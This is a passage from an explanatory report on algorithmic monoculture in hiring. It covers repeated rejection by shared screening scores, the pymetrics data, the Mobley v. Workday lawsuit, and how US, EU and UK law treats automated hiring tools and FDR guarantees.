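A wrong rejection matters less if the next employer makes its own assessment. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each one's screen wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the screens make their mistakes independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, the probability is 0.3. The average number of rejections per applicant is three in both cases, but with the shared score, all ten employers reject the same 300 or so of every 1,000 qualified applicants.

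Even partly shared software can have a large effect. Suppose the ten employers use different scores but the same CV parser, which garbles 10% of CVs so badly that every score rejects them. If each score also independently rejects 22% of the other qualified applicants, each employer's error rate is still 30%. The probability of ten rejections is then about 10%, almost entirely because of the parser.

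Conformal selection can reduce the effect of a shared score because each employer's cut-off depends on its own target, calibration data and applicants. The applicant is rejected by all ten employers only if she scores below the lowest of their cut-offs. But all ten can still reject the same qualified people while each meets its cap on the false discovery rate.

An algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can harm employers as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the 2021 model, in which two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate public one. If both use the public ranking, the second firm hires from the same list as the first, so its choice draws on no new information.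 Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain assumptions, each firm can prefer the public ranking whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if both used their own.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a similar effect with many firms. If each firm has its own algorithm, and the algorithms are equally accurate and make independent errors, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

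### How often one vendor rejects the same people

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated rejection in data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied for another job. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

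Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

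Next, 495 models scored a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. At least 52 models recommended each of these applicants, so none was rejected by every model, but people apply to only some jobs. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

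These figures don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the data contain no measure of who was qualified, and accurate screens would also reject the same weak candidates. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined the 2022 callback experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But its fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so they lacked the differences in ability that would lead employers to reject the same people.

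Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 model) argue that critics overstate the harm to applicants. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Independent screens let more people through without creating more jobs. An applicant whom one firm rejects may also become the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her have already been hired. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to detect in one algorithm than in many. They accept that separate algorithms can collect more information, but suggest that a shared algorithm could combine them all, if that proves practical.

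Their argument is strong on how many people lack jobs but weaker on which people do. The applicant whose CV the parser garbles will keep losing out to others as long as employers share that parser. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to respond when someone gains experience or qualifications, but this parser would not pass that information on.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether the vendor of a widely used screening system can be liable for repeated rejections. Derek Mobley says he made more than 100 applications to companies using Workday's HR software platform and that none succeeded, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer, as Law and the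 Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

The main rulings so far are:

- **July 2024.** Judge Rita Lin let the claims of disparate impact proceed on the agent theory but dismissed those of intentional discrimination, in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.
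- **May 2025.** The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Lin found that Mobley had alleged a unified policy, namely the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people.
- **March 2026.** Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken Workday's view, HR Dive reports.
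- **June 2026.** Lin allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
- **July 2026.** The court refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age claim, as Mealey's (2026), in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, reported.

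None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings but not the plaintiffs' side. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

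Applicants never see their scores, so they struggle to prove in a lawsuit that a score caused their rejection, as Workday's argument about missing evidence shows.

A cap on the FDR would do little to help Workday at this hearing, which concerns whether the applicants' claims have enough in common. It also would not rebut the underlying claim, because a shortlist can meet any cap without including anyone over 40.

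### Proving that a score is job-related

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under the statute, a disparate-impact case proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
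3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that serves its needs and discriminates less.

The FDR guarantee doesn't help the employer in the first step, which depends on selection rates. In the second step, the guarantee alone proves nothing about the score, because it holds even if the scores are random numbers. The calibration data could still provide evidence similar to a validity study if "qualified" means good job performance and high scorers were qualified far more often than low scorers. If "qualified" means that a recruiter liked the application, the data can show only that the score predicts recruiters' judgments.

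In the third step, the guarantee could even help the applicant. Suppose two scores both produce shortlists of 100 people with an FDR of 10%, but the first selects women at 60% of the rate for men and the second at 90%. If the employer uses the first, the applicant could use the employer's own figures to argue that the second would serve it equally well.

Employers have an easier defense under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. They can show that a practice relies on a reasonable factor other than age, so evidence that the score selects qualified people would help them more. But they would still have to show how that evidence relates to the job.

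Title VII also limits what an employer can do about unequal results. Since 1991 it has banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If groups are defined by race or sex, this probably rules out FASI, the method from the previous section that calibrates each group separately. Using a single threshold for FASI's R-values is unlikely to avoid the ban, because the statute also prohibits altering test results in any other way on these grounds. Dropping men from a shortlist to balance it, as DACS can do, risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

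The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, to stop using disparate-impact theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had already removed its AI guidance from its website, and in September 2025 it moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases.

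Applicants can still sue because an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Mobley's case has continued through 2026. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases but more private lawsuits and state agency claims. An employer therefore still needs evidence that its score is job-related.

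### When a score may be a consumer report

Some applicants have turned to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them. If a vendor's score counts as a consumer report, the employer would need the applicant's written permission to obtain it. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could dispute errors, and the vendor would usually have 30 days to investigate.

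Two applicants made this claim against Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, in a California lawsuit filed in January 2026. They allege that it assembled information about them from outside sources and scored them without the required notices. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses data that candidates share and its customers provide. The source of the data matters because the Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor whose software only processes an employer's own applications has a better argument that the Act doesn't cover it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that the Act can cover algorithmic scores for hiring, but withdrew it in May 2025.

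An FDR guarantee is no defence to such a claim. The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure that information about the individual is as accurate as possible, but the guarantee allows any number of errors about particular people as long as the average share of unqualified candidates on the shortlist is low enough. The guarantee also doesn't replace the notices.

### New York City and the states

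New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring. The employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares groups' selection rates or scores but doesn't examine who was qualified, so a cap on the FDR is irrelevant to it.

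The audits can also miss differences between jobs when a vendor pools data from many employers. Across all jobs in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the positions they could test had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

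*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak. The city had found one apparent breach among 32 companies, but when the state comptroller reviewed the same companies in a December 2025 audit, it found at least 17. Employers can also avoid the law by deciding that their software doesn't assist them substantially enough to be covered.

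Several states have added their own rules:

- **Connecticut.** Since October 1, 2026, employers can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. An employer that relied on conformal selection would still be responsible for the shortlist.
- **Illinois.** Since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and they have to tell applicants when they use it. An FDR cap doesn't prevent such an effect.
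- **California.** Since October 1, 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and evidence of anti-bias testing can count in a discrimination case. An FDR cap isn't an anti-bias test, but the stored records could serve as calibration data. From January 1, 2027, privacy rules will also require many businesses to give notice and, on request, an explanation when software replaces human judgement in hiring.

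### Explanation and human review in Europe

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Its preamble gives online recruitment as an example. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, applicants have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision.

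An employer can't always avoid these duties by having a recruiter make the final decision. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores determine which applications a recruiter reads.

Applicants are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, another case about credit, the court ruled in February 2025 that disclosing a complex formula isn't enough. The company has to explain clearly which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result could be enough. Under conformal selection, that depends on the rest of the pool. An employer could tell the applicant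 who scored 0.60 that a score above 0.62 would have been sufficient, but only by assuming the other applications stayed the same. The employer would also have to explain which facts led to the 0.60. A cap on the FDR doesn't help the employer give these explanations, because it isn't a reason for her result.

The EU's AI Act goes further and classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document their systems and design them so people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants when it is used on them. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters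 Into Force* (2026). The GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

The FDR guarantee is more useful under the AI Act than under the other laws. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and vendors have to state how they measured it. A tested FDR could be one of those measures if vendors also report its conditions, such as a stable applicant pool, and the share of qualified people rejected. It wouldn't satisfy the duty of human oversight, which requires that overseers be able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Wilson and colleagues observed this tendency.

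The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision's main elements and the system's role in it. This right covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't use it until the postponed rules apply. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make more decisions automatically than the GDPR does. Employers must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene.
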